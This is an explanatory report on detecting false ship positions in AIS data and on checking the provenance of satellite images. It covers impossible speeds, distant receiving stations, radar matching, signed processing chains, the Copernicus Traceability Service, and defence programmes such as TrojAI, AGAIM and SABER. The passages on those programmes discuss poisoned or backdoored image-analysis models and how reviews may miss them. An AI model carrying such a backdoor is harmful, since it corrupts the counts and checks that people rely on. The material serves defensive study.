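Insurers and ports treat a switched-off transmitter as a warning sign. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, point out that a crew can avoid raising this suspicion by broadcasting a false track. People in the harbour can see where the ship really is, but the false track can still fool distant observers such as regulators and commodity trackers.

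### Implied speed

The simplest check is to calculate a ship's speed from the distance and time between two of its position reports. If a tanker reports one position at 10:00 and another 18 km away at 10:06, its implied speed is 180 km/h, or 97 knots. Large tankers sail at about 15 knots, so at least one of the positions or times must be wrong.

Small jumps in position can also fail the check. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring* (Park, Cho and Son, 2026) found two ships around South Korea whose positions repeatedly jumped by about 197 m in one second. A jump that size implies a speed of about 383 knots, but the speeds the ships reported hardly changed.

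An impossible speed doesn't reveal its cause, which is often mundane. If two ships share an identity number, software that joins their reports into one track will show a single ship leaping back and forth. Park and colleagues removed almost a million such reports, from only 144 identity numbers. They also removed 2.4 million stale reports that the network had resent with new timestamps, which affected a third of all the ships.

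In one example, a ship was moving at 7.1 m/s when the network repeated one of its reports 57 seconds late. By then the ship was about 400 m further on. If its next genuine report had arrived ten seconds later, the ship would have appeared to travel about 475 m in those ten seconds. That is about 47.5 m/s, above the researchers' limit of 30 m/s.

Faulty equipment causes many of the remaining alarms. After this cleaning, 5,242 ships still had at least one impossible movement, but 76 of them produced 86% of the suspect reports. One ship had scattered positions on all 47 days it reported.

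The check also misses any false track that moves at a believable speed, so it mostly catches careless falsification.

### Stations that are too far away

AIS messages travel by short-range radio, so a shore station that receives one must be fairly close to the ship. The American environmental monitoring non-profit SkyTruth (2023), which uses satellite data, states that 99% of the messages shore stations receive come from within 50 nautical miles.

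This helped expose four tankers in the Black Sea in early 2023. Their broadcasts placed them near Bulgaria and Romania, but a station in the Kerch Strait, about 400 miles away, was receiving signals from two of them. A station at the Russian port of Novorossiysk picked up a third.

The receiving station also indicates where a ship really is. One of the tankers, the Ginza, sent more than 12,000 false positions in under seven weeks. Because the Kerch station was receiving its signals, analysts had only a few docks and anchorages to search, and they found a closely matching ship in satellite images of the port of Taman. A port map showed that the ship's berth handled only food exports, in this case sunflower seed oil, although the analysts had assumed it was collecting petroleum. An oil-flow service that identified the port but not the berth could have counted a petroleum cargo that probably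 didn't exist.

The check works only if the data supplier records which station received each message and that station keeps running. The Kerch station stopped reporting in late March 2023, and the analysts never identified a station that had received the fourth tanker's false positions.

### Ships that jump together

A crew or a broken receiver normally changes the reported position of one ship, whereas interference should change several at once. Three studies from 2026 use this difference to find interference in AIS data. Two were mentioned above, and the third, *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026), describes a public tool that looks for ships whose reported positions jump to the same false place.

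| | Winkel and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Raymaker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Shore stations in many countries, mid-December 2025 to mid-February 2026 | 966 million messages from 37,460 ships around South Korea, November and December 2024 | Satellites and shore stations worldwide, over 367,000 ships, late November 2024 to early February 2025 |
| Suspicious behaviour by one ship | A jump that exceeds set limits on distance and speed | An implied speed of at least 30 m/s (58 knots), or a silence longer than both one minute and three times the ship's usual interval | A speed above 60 knots, a position over 5 km from the predicted one, or a position on land, in at least 70% of reports over 30 minutes |
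| Link between ships | At least two ships start within about 10 km of each other and land within about 10 m of each other | Suspicious reports less than 10 km and 30 minutes apart, from at least 60% of the ships in the area | Lines drawn along the ships' jumps cross at five or more points close together (a 50 km search radius) |
| Result | Repeated events in the Baltic, the Black Sea, Murmansk, Moscow and Haifa | 48 events with distorted tracks and 98 with lost signals | 31 zones, 22 of them with strong evidence of interference |
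| Validation | Inspection by eye, which also revealed probable false alarms | The period overlaps with jamming that South Korea announced, but the researchers couldn't match individual events | 13 zones fit documented interference; at 22 busy ports, the method flagged at most 1% of ships |

Requiring an event to involve several ships removes most of the alarms. Of the 5,242 ships with impossible movements in the Korean data, only 134 were part of a final event.

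When many ships stop reporting at once, the receivers also need to be checked, because a receiver failure can look like jamming. On 26 December 2024, five ships southwest of Jeju Island stopped reporting for 977 seconds. Reports from 356 other ships within about 150 km kept arriving, so the receiving network was working. Park and colleagues therefore consider jamming likely, though AIS data alone can't prove it.

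Some of the findings support each other. Winkel and colleagues saw the reported positions of ships near Haifa jump to a point near Queen Alia airport in Jordan in January 2026. Raymaker and colleagues, using a different data supplier, had found ships off the same coast jumping to the same airport about a year earlier. Both groups also found ships apparently sailing in near-perfect circles in the Black Sea.

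The evidence for six of the 13 "documented" zones is indirect. These six are in East Asia, and the evidence for them is earlier reports of similar circles off China rather than records of the events themselves.

Errors can also affect several ships at once. SeaSpoofFinder flags many events around Amsterdam every day, and in some of them the ships' reported positions jump briefly to Africa. Winkel and colleagues think this is partly caused by a data fault that places a ship back at the port it has just left. If the fault affects two ships from the same port, they pass the test.

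The studies also disagree about what a data error looks like. Winkel and colleagues discard jumps that run almost exactly north–south or east–west, because one corrupted coordinate would produce them. Raymaker and colleagues found jumps of this kind by nearly 200 ships in the Gulf of Mexico, all on 31 December 2024, and classed them as newly discovered interference. The same event appears in public US government data, so a fault at their own supplier probably didn't cause it. But the Gulf finding seems less certain than the Black Sea ones, because no outside report confirms it and a common decoding fault could produce a similar pattern.

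Interference can delay cargo as well as distort records of it. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after its reported position shifted onto a false straight line, and it stayed aground for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues found that other ships' reported positions had been displaced along the same latitude, to the fifth decimal place, that January. Interference also occurs outside conflict zones. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe an episode on 29 January that involved seven ships approaching the port of Long Beach.

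False positions are harder to classify when crews coordinate them. h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026) summarises an October investigation by Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London, which found at least 12 sanctioned Russian tankers in the Black Sea using identical devices to send false positions. The positions all froze at 08:13 UTC, as they might under interference, and six of the ships appeared in two places at once, as they might if another ship were using the same identity number.

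The ships' flags may help distinguish interference from deliberate deception. The typical interference zone that Raymaker and colleagues found contained ships from 30 flag states, which could hardly have coordinated a deception. Nearly all of the 12 tankers, however, had switched to the Russian flag within a year.

### Matching radar detections to AIS tracks

Radar images are the strongest check because they don't depend on anything the ship transmits. Steel ships reflect radar well, so they appear as bright spots on a dark sea. The images usually come from the Sentinel-1 satellites, which are also used to measure oil tanks.

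Software first finds the bright spots and selects the AIS reports from the same area and time. A ship rarely reports at the exact moment of the image, so the software estimates its position from the reports before and after:

estimated position = first position + (time since first report ÷ time between reports) × (second position − first position)

If a tanker reports its position at 02:30 and again at 02:50, 8 km further on, it should be 9/20 of the way along, or 3.6 km from the first point, when the satellite passes at 02:39. The software then looks for a bright spot in the radar image within a set distance of that estimated position.

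That distance can't be too small, because radar shows moving ships slightly out of place:

shift = distance to satellite × ship's speed towards the satellite ÷ satellite's speed

If a radar satellite is 850 km away and travelling at 7.5 km/s, a ship approaching it at 5 m/s appears in the image about 570 m from its true position. Long gaps between position reports add a larger error, since a ship that turned between two reports an hour apart could be several kilometres from its estimated position. Allowing a larger distance between the estimated position and the ship in the image accommodates these errors, but makes the software more likely to pair a report with the wrong ship.

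*AI at Sea, Year Six* (2025) describes SatShipAI, a system that has compared Sentinel-1 images with AIS data around Denmark for six years. It sorts the ships it detects into three groups: "matched" ships have an AIS signal, "dark" ships have none, and "unmatched" ships have too little data to classify either way. Radar results are available about seven hours after the image, but the comparison with AIS takes about three days because the system waits for the Danish authorities to release their records. Three days is fast enough for an auditor but probably too slow for a trader, who would need a commercial AIS feed.

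A search for false positions starts with an AIS report and checks whether the radar image shows a ship there. If the ship is small, its absence is weak evidence, because Sentinel-1 reliably detects only ships over 50 m long. The automatic search that found the four Black Sea tankers considers only ships over 80 m. Those tankers were about 180 m long, and one of them, the Tivy Gold, was absent from 11 images.

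A bright spot at a ship's reported position supports the report less strongly than empty sea there contradicts it. At this resolution, the image shows only a ship's rough dimensions, so a false position in a busy anchorage might match another ship.

The satellite also has to pass over during the false track. It covers a given place in Europe about every other day, so a false track that lasts six hours has roughly a one-in-eight chance (6 ÷ 48) of coinciding with an image. A track that lasts a week should coincide with three or four.

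### The tanker Skipper

The US Coast Guard boarded the oil tanker Skipper on 10 December 2025, and American officials accused it of broadcasting false positions. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity*, published the following month, confirms that it did and shows that interference and falsification can occur on the same ship within hours of each other.

On 5 July 2025, from 16:34 to 17:07 UTC, the Skipper's reported position jumped to an Iranian oil terminal near Bidkhun and moved in circles. SkyTruth attributes this to outside interference, which has become common in the region. A few hours later, the ship began to report movements that no real vessel would make, which the crew probably faked.

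Sentinel-1 passed over at 02:39 UTC on 6 July and recorded no ship at the position the Skipper was broadcasting. The tanker is 333 m long, or over 30 pixels in a typical Sentinel-1 image, so it should have been clearly visible. The image proves that the position was false, but it doesn't prove that the crew falsified it, since interference can also cause false positions. The evidence against the crew is the unnatural track, which continued until 9 July, long after the circling had stopped, and where the ship really went.

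The false track led to the northwestern Persian Gulf, near Iraqi waters. TankerTrackers.com, a company that follows oil shipments, told SkyTruth that the Skipper was at the terminal on Iran's Kharg Island on 8 July. The ship then sailed to China, apparently loaded, and broadcast its true position on the way. Tankers of this size carry about two million barrels, so an estimate of oil flows based only on AIS could have counted that much Iranian oil as Iraqi, even though the delivery in China was real and visible.

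The ship probably did it again from 27 October to 8 December, when it seemed to drift off Guyana. The New York Times published an image of it at a Venezuelan oil terminal on 18 November.

### Warships that were never there

Someone can also invent a track that no ship transmitted. Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that monitors ships, first noticed this when sailing boats appeared to be crossing the Atlantic. The boats belonged to simulated races. Somebody had fed their positions into a public AIS site, and other data services took them from there.

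Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes a more serious case, in which nine Swedish naval ships appeared to be on manoeuvres in the Baltic on 4 and 5 February 2021. The Swedish Navy confirmed that the positions were false. The tracks looked realistic, but the full AIS messages had an unusual pattern. Analysts searched Global Fishing Watch's worldwide records for that pattern and found it in the tracks of nearly 100 naval ships between August 2020 and July 2021.

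A comparison of the tracks with satellite images confirmed false positions for 15 ships from seven countries. The images never showed a ship at the reported position when the pattern was present, and always showed one when the same ships' messages were normal. The pattern is therefore a convincing sign of falsification, but many of the other tracks could not be checked because no satellite had passed at the right time.

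The case of the US survey ship Bruce C. Heezen shows why several checks are useful. Its false track entered the Baltic on 23 September 2020, and four days later the real ship was off Virginia. Covering the roughly 7,000 km between them would take an average speed of about 39 knots, which is impossible for such a ship but would pass a 60-knot limit. A radar image from 18 September settled the matter, showing no trace of the 100 m ship although two fishing trawlers of 27 m and 35 m were visible nearby.

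Nobody has established who made these tracks or how they got into the data. Invented ships still appear on tracking sites. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that a non-existent Iranian supertanker showed up around 21 November, apparently passing the American blockade. A service that relied on the signal could have added two million barrels to its estimate of Iran's exports.

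### How many false positions go unnoticed

This evidence is closer to real logistics than laboratory tests of poisoned images are. The position messages are the kind that oil-flow services use every day, the deception involved real ships and cargoes, and radar provides an independent check. But nobody has a complete list of false positions at sea, so researchers can't count how many a detector misses. They can in laboratory tests, because they plant the false data themselves.

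Park and colleagues say they therefore can't calculate how many events their method misses or how many of its alarms are false. They cite a survey of 44 earlier studies of AIS anomalies, none of which tested its method against confirmed interference.

Raymaker and colleagues call their result a lower bound. Their method excludes displacements under 5 km, episodes shorter than 30 minutes and anything that affects only one ship. The last exclusion matters most for trade, because a crew hiding cargo usually acts alone. When they looked at sanctioned ships separately, they estimated that 16 to 215 had probably falsified their positions, depending on how strict the test was.

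The total number of false tracks can be estimated from the overlap between two detection methods, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by counting it twice. If one method found 40 false tracks, a second found 30, and 20 were on both lists, the total would be about 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20). This assumes that whether one method misses a track is unrelated to whether the other does. All three interference studies exclude lone ships, so even perfect agreement between them would give no information about ships that falsify their positions alone.

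Port records could help because they don't depend on AIS or on a satellite passing at the right time. For the Katsuyama, the Black Sea tanker whose false signals no identified station had received, records from the Indian port of Kandla showed that it delivered 34,500 tonnes of sunflower seed oil in May 2023. They didn't show where it had been during the month of false positions before it loaded that cargo.

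## Official guidance, file checks and defence programmes

A ship's position report includes nothing a distant buyer can use to check who sent it, but the maker of an image file can attach evidence of where the file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Governments and standards bodies have promoted such evidence for several years. Their publications cover requirements, advice, trials and working services. Published guidance isn't proof that anyone follows it, and even a working service may never have prevented a false inventory figure.

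### Mostly advice

The main US guidance on this subject is voluntary. *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners, covers the data used to train and run AI systems. According to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025), the sheet recommends using digital signatures to verify trusted revisions, tracking data provenance and using secure infrastructure. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review the advice.

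For a stock service, signatures would be especially useful for training labels. Suppose its staff approve 5,000 tank pictures with their fill levels and sign the whole set. If somebody later changes 50 fill levels, the signature no longer matches. But if 50 false levels were already in the set when the staff approved it, the signature would be valid and the model would still learn from them.

The NIST guide by Vassilev and colleagues classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, among other things. A service can use this classification to decide what to test for, but it needs other tools to run the tests.

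SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* reports that image companies must show tight control of their supply chains and strong cybersecurity to win government contracts. These requirements apply to the company as a whole and don't necessarily give a buyer a way to check a particular file.

### A hash, a signature and a provenance record

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that software calculates from every byte of a file. A toy version shows the idea. Multiply each pixel's brightness by its position in a row, add the results, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. For a row of four pixels inside a tank, two of bright roof and two of shadow, this gives

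1 × 200 + 2 × 200 + 3 × 60 + 4 × 60 = 1,020, remainder 50

If a forger lengthens the shadow by darkening the second pixel to 60, the total falls to 740 and the remainder becomes 61, so the change is detectable. But the forger can also darken the first pixel from 200 to 189, which brings the remainder back to 50. Designers of real hash functions aim to make such compensating changes impossible to find in practice. With a 256-bit hash, an altered file has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of matching the original's hash by accident.

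The buyer also needs the right hash, because someone who can replace a picture on a server may also be able to replace the hash listed beside it.

A *digital signature* solves that problem. The satellite operator keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

Verify(public key, hash of the file received, signature) = valid or invalid

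Only someone with the private key can make a valid signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The buyer still has to know that the public key belongs to the operator, and usually relies on a certificate from an organisation they both trust.

A provenance record for a tank picture might give the satellite, the time, the camera angle and each later processing step. *Content Credentials*, the technical specification for a general standard of the same name from a coalition called C2PA, describes how software binds statements about a file and a signature into a unit called a manifest. Trust in the manifest depends on who signed it, so a buyer who accepts any valid signature will also accept a forger's.

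Adopting Content Credentials is voluntary (C2PA, 2025). In January 2025 the NSA advised organisations to start preparing for them, although it called provenance standards "nascent and rapidly evolving". Neither document is evidence that satellite operators use Content Credentials.

The table shows what tampering each kind of evidence would reveal in a tank picture, assuming that the provenance record includes the capture time and that the buyer reads it.

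| What happens | Hash listed beside the file | Operator's signature on the file | Signed provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reseller lengthens a shadow | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| An intruder changes the file and the listed hash | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Someone sends last month's picture as this week's | Missed | Caught only if the signed file contains the date | Caught |
| An employee alters the picture before anyone signs it | Missed | Missed | Missed |
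| The operator signs an invented scene | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The site's owner paints a tank's roof | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A false scene could realistically carry a valid signature. The doctored picture of a Dutch air base mentioned earlier came from the company that sold it, so if that company had signed the file, the signature would have been valid.

Signing pictures earlier leaves less time for tampering. Crosby and Brenning, at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, present a hardware design for satellites that records and signs the time, place and content of each picture at capture. A picture altered on the ground would then no longer match its signature.

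### Why an honest image can fail the check

Most buyers receive processed images, and processing changes a file's hash even when nobody has tampered with it. Reprojection fits an image to a map grid, whose points rarely fall exactly on the original pixels. If a grid point lies halfway between a roof pixel of 200 and a shadow pixel of 60, the software may give it their average, 130. Colour correction might multiply every value by 1.1, turning 60 into 66. Tiling can leave pixel values unchanged, but it cuts one file into many, each with a different hash from the original. Saving the same pixels with different compression also changes the hash.

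A chain of signed steps deals with this by recording a hash before and after each change. The example below shortens each hash to four characters.

| Step | Who signs | Hash of the input | Hash of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Satellite operator | – | a41f |
| Reprojection | Satellite operator | a41f | 7c09 |
| Colour correction | Reseller | 7c09 | e2b8 |
| Tiling | Stock service | e2b8 | 51d3 for the tile with the tank |

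A checker verifies the four signatures, confirms that each output hash matches the next input hash, and compares the last output hash with the tile. If somebody lengthened a shadow between reprojection and colour correction, the reseller's input hash would no longer be 7c09. The mismatch would also show at which point someone changed the file, which a forgery detector can't do.

The chain doesn't prove that each step did only what its label claims. A dishonest reseller could lengthen the shadow during colour correction and sign the result. To catch this, the checker would have to repeat the step with the input file and the exact settings. Different software versions may round numbers differently, so the two results might not have the same hash. But the checker could compare the pixels, allowing for small differences, and still find a shadow that had grown by five pixels.

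### Copernicus has a working service

Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme, already offers file checks of this kind through its Traceability Service, which ESA describes in an interface document from October 2024. The service keeps signed records, called traces, of when an image product was created, copied, deleted or declared obsolete. A trace can also list the products used to make a new one, so a user can follow a finished image back towards the raw data.

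A company that measures oil tanks with Sentinel-1 could check an image in four steps:

1. It downloads the image product and calculates its hash with BLAKE3, the service's default method.
2. It asks the service whether that hash is valid for the product's name. This doesn't require an account.
3. It verifies the signature on the trace, which the free program Copernicus Data Space Ecosystem's *trace-cli* can do.
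4. If the trace lists inputs, it repeats the check on those.

Sentinel product names include the capture time. If someone renamed last month's image as this week's, the hash would not be valid for the new name.

The service can also store hashes for parts of a product, so a user who downloads only one band can check it. But a matching hash for that band doesn't verify a separate file that contains the time or the viewing angle, and the radar method for tanks uses that angle to calculate heights. It is therefore better for an analyst to check the whole product.

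Traces begin when the product is created, so the service would miss anything that happened to the data earlier. It also doesn't track how customers use the images. If Copernicus declares an image obsolete because of faulty calibration, an inventory company can find the models trained on it only if it has kept its own list of training images.

ESA (2020) describes an earlier, less centralised prototype that used a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to rewrite, to verify the integrity and time of satellite products. The Copernicus service uses one central registry, which is probably simpler to run but requires users to trust whoever runs it. The interface document doesn't show how many users check their files.

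### Trials by standards bodies and companies

The Open Geospatial Consortium (OGC), which develops standards for geospatial data, has tested ways to maintain trust in data across several processing steps. In the trial described in OGC's *Testbed-20* (2025), the company Secure Dimensions built a process that ran only if the user presented a certificate for the input image. The process then created the output, issued a new certificate for it and recorded what it had done. Such a process counts as trusted only if someone has inspected its code and a trusted operator runs it. These requirements partly address the problem of the dishonest reseller.

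These certificates are stored separately from the image and identify it by its hash. Operators can therefore keep their existing file formats and equipment, and an issuer can revoke a certificate later.

A second company, Spacebel, made signed credentials for satellite products and simulated providers such as ESA. It left out the accreditation of issuers, which determines who may vouch for which data. That omission matters because a valid signature gives little assurance if the signer is unsuitable. The participants also found that none of the available tools for looking up signers' identities was general enough for a production system.

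The same trial planned a certified map for emergencies that would combine an AI-sharpened Sentinel-2 image with roads from OpenStreetMap. Certificates could show which inputs went into the map and whether anyone changed it afterwards, but not whether the detail added by the AI matches the ground or whether every road exists. Shadows in an AI-sharpened image would need their own accuracy test if used for a stock count.

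OGC states that its Testbed-20 document is not a standard and that buyers should not cite it as mandatory technology in procurement.

The next trial, Testbed-21, ran for seven months with funding from NASA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses images and maps for the US government. OGC reports that at demonstrations on 6 and 7 May 2026, participants published and checked evidence about where data came from. They also worked on GIMI, a format that packages images and video with machine-readable information about them. The clearest practical result so far is an amendment to HEIF, an international image standard, but it concerns faster access to large tiled images, not tampering. In an undated article, OGC described a comprehensive trust model as still incomplete.

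Other projects were also at the trial stage when they last reported. The SITH project, which ESA supports, plans to sign satellite images and trace each processing step. It would also rate the companies in the chain, using background checks and certifications. These ratings might help when a supplier puts a valid signature on a false scene, though a reputable supplier can still have a dishonest employee. According to ESA's *SITH*, by March 2025 the developers had gathered requirements, designed a first user interface and prepared their computing environment. The page also notes that space companies not covered by regulation have little motivation to protect their systems, which may slow adoption.

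Guardtime's *Revolutionizing Earth Observation Data Provenance Management* introduces Trace4EO, a project that began in June 2025 and brings together three European companies to track Earth observation data. TrustChain, an open-source project, implements OGC's framework. OSGeo's *TrustChain* (2026), the summary of a September talk, claims that a cryptographic fingerprint proves a dataset's origin, integrity and provenance. However, a fingerprint alone can't prove origin, because anyone can calculate one for any file. Proving origin also requires a signature from an identifiable source.

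National mapping agencies are at an earlier stage. *European Test bed* (Kumar, 2026), a set of slides from a March appeal for sponsors, lists growing demands on the agencies for traceable data alongside their limited money and staff. The proposed programme includes work on signatures and processing histories, and would produce prototypes and guidance, according to OGC's *What is the Testbed on Trusted Data and Systems?* The agencies would have to build the working systems themselves.

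### What image sellers do now

Commercial sellers rely heavily on the chain of custody, the record of who handled an image from order to delivery. Executives told SpaceNews that experienced operators deliver each image with details of the sensor, time, place and chain of custody. Leading sellers also forbid customers to resell images. These accounts come from the companies themselves, which have an interest in presenting their practice as reliable.

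The details can expose a careless fake even without a signature. On 28 February 2026, a colour picture of a burning ship at Iran's Konarak naval base appeared on X. It closely resembled a WorldView-1 satellite image that Vantor had released that day, but WorldView-1 takes only black-and-white pictures. Vantor concluded that someone had used AI to add the colour. SpaceNews attributes the post to MizarVision, but the post may have come from an impostor account like the one described earlier.

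Published orbital data can also be used to check an image's stated capture time. If a file lists a certain satellite as having photographed a tank farm at 10:30, anyone can calculate whether the satellite was in view at that moment. A satellite in low orbit passes out of view within minutes, so this check will often expose an invented time, but it will miss a forgery that uses the time of a real pass.

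### Defence programmes

A genuine image can still give a wrong count if the model that reads it is faulty or poisoned. The TrojAI contests tested models for hidden behaviour. In September 2024, NGA launched AGAIM, a pilot accreditation scheme with a broader scope (NGA, 2024). It evaluates the methods behind a model and the robustness of its development and test procedures.

Such a review might find that a developer used images of unknown origin or never tested the model on images from a new satellite. It is less likely to find a backdoor carefully planted during training, unless the procedures include a search for one. NGA lists AGAIM alongside a training and certification scheme for people who write or use its AI.

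The agency has since opened an accreditation campaign to companies. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, a repost of a SpaceNews report from May 2026, describes a 90-day process for validating image-analysis algorithms. Accreditation could give a company a commercial advantage, but it does not definitively show how well a model would resist an attack on a stock count.

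DARPA, the US military's research agency, is working on attacks under more realistic conditions. It points out that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they had complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings. The results may not show how well an attack would work in a real operation. The same limit applies to much of the evidence on poisoned overhead images.

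DARPA's programme on this problem is called SABER. According to DARPA's *SABER*, much existing work on robustness has dealt with natural changes in the data, such as when a model moves to an unfamiliar environment, rather than with deliberate attacks by an enemy. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) reports that DARPA asked industry for proposals in March 2025. The attacks of interest include data poisoning, physical patches that mislead a model, and theft of the model itself.

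SABER's scope is fairly close to stock counting. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme to discriminative AI, which recognises or classifies things instead of generating text. This includes models that find vehicles in images but excludes language models. The programme also counts tampering with a model's software environment as a valid attack. F-Secure described a similar software route into a car-counting service.

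### How civilian and military checks differ

The table gives a broad comparison. Individual companies and countries vary, and armed forces publish too little about their procedures to confirm the details.

| | Stock services and auditors | Armed forces and intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Open to all for some satellites, such as Sentinel-1; for commercial images, buyers mostly depend on the operator's processing | Available from a country's own satellites; for commercial images, it depends on the contract |
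| Secrecy | Can usually show outsiders the image and its history | May have to hide where a picture was taken, by what, and how well the checks work |
| A second image | Must buy one or find a free one, and can lose access | Can direct their own satellites, if they have them, and also buy commercial images |

A checker who has the raw data can process it again and compare the result with the delivered image. Military users don't always have the raw data. NGA does much of its AI work on classified systems, but it increasingly depends on commercial technology, so it also has to trust outside suppliers.

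Secrecy makes independent checking harder, though cryptography can sometimes help. The certificates in Testbed-20 support zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the facts behind it. For example, the holder of an image could prove that the image covers a certain port without disclosing its full extent. The proof would confirm only what the certificate states, and an outsider still couldn't check the pixels for signs of editing.

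The ability to order a second image is probably the largest practical difference. Civilian users normally have a choice of operators, and Ursa Space compares radar, optical images and AIS for its customers. But governments can reduce that choice. Planet's block on its Middle East images began in early April 2026 and had no end date, according to GIJN (2026). An auditor who wanted a new image of a Gulf tank farm could no longer get one from Planet and might have had to use Sentinel-1's much coarser radar images.
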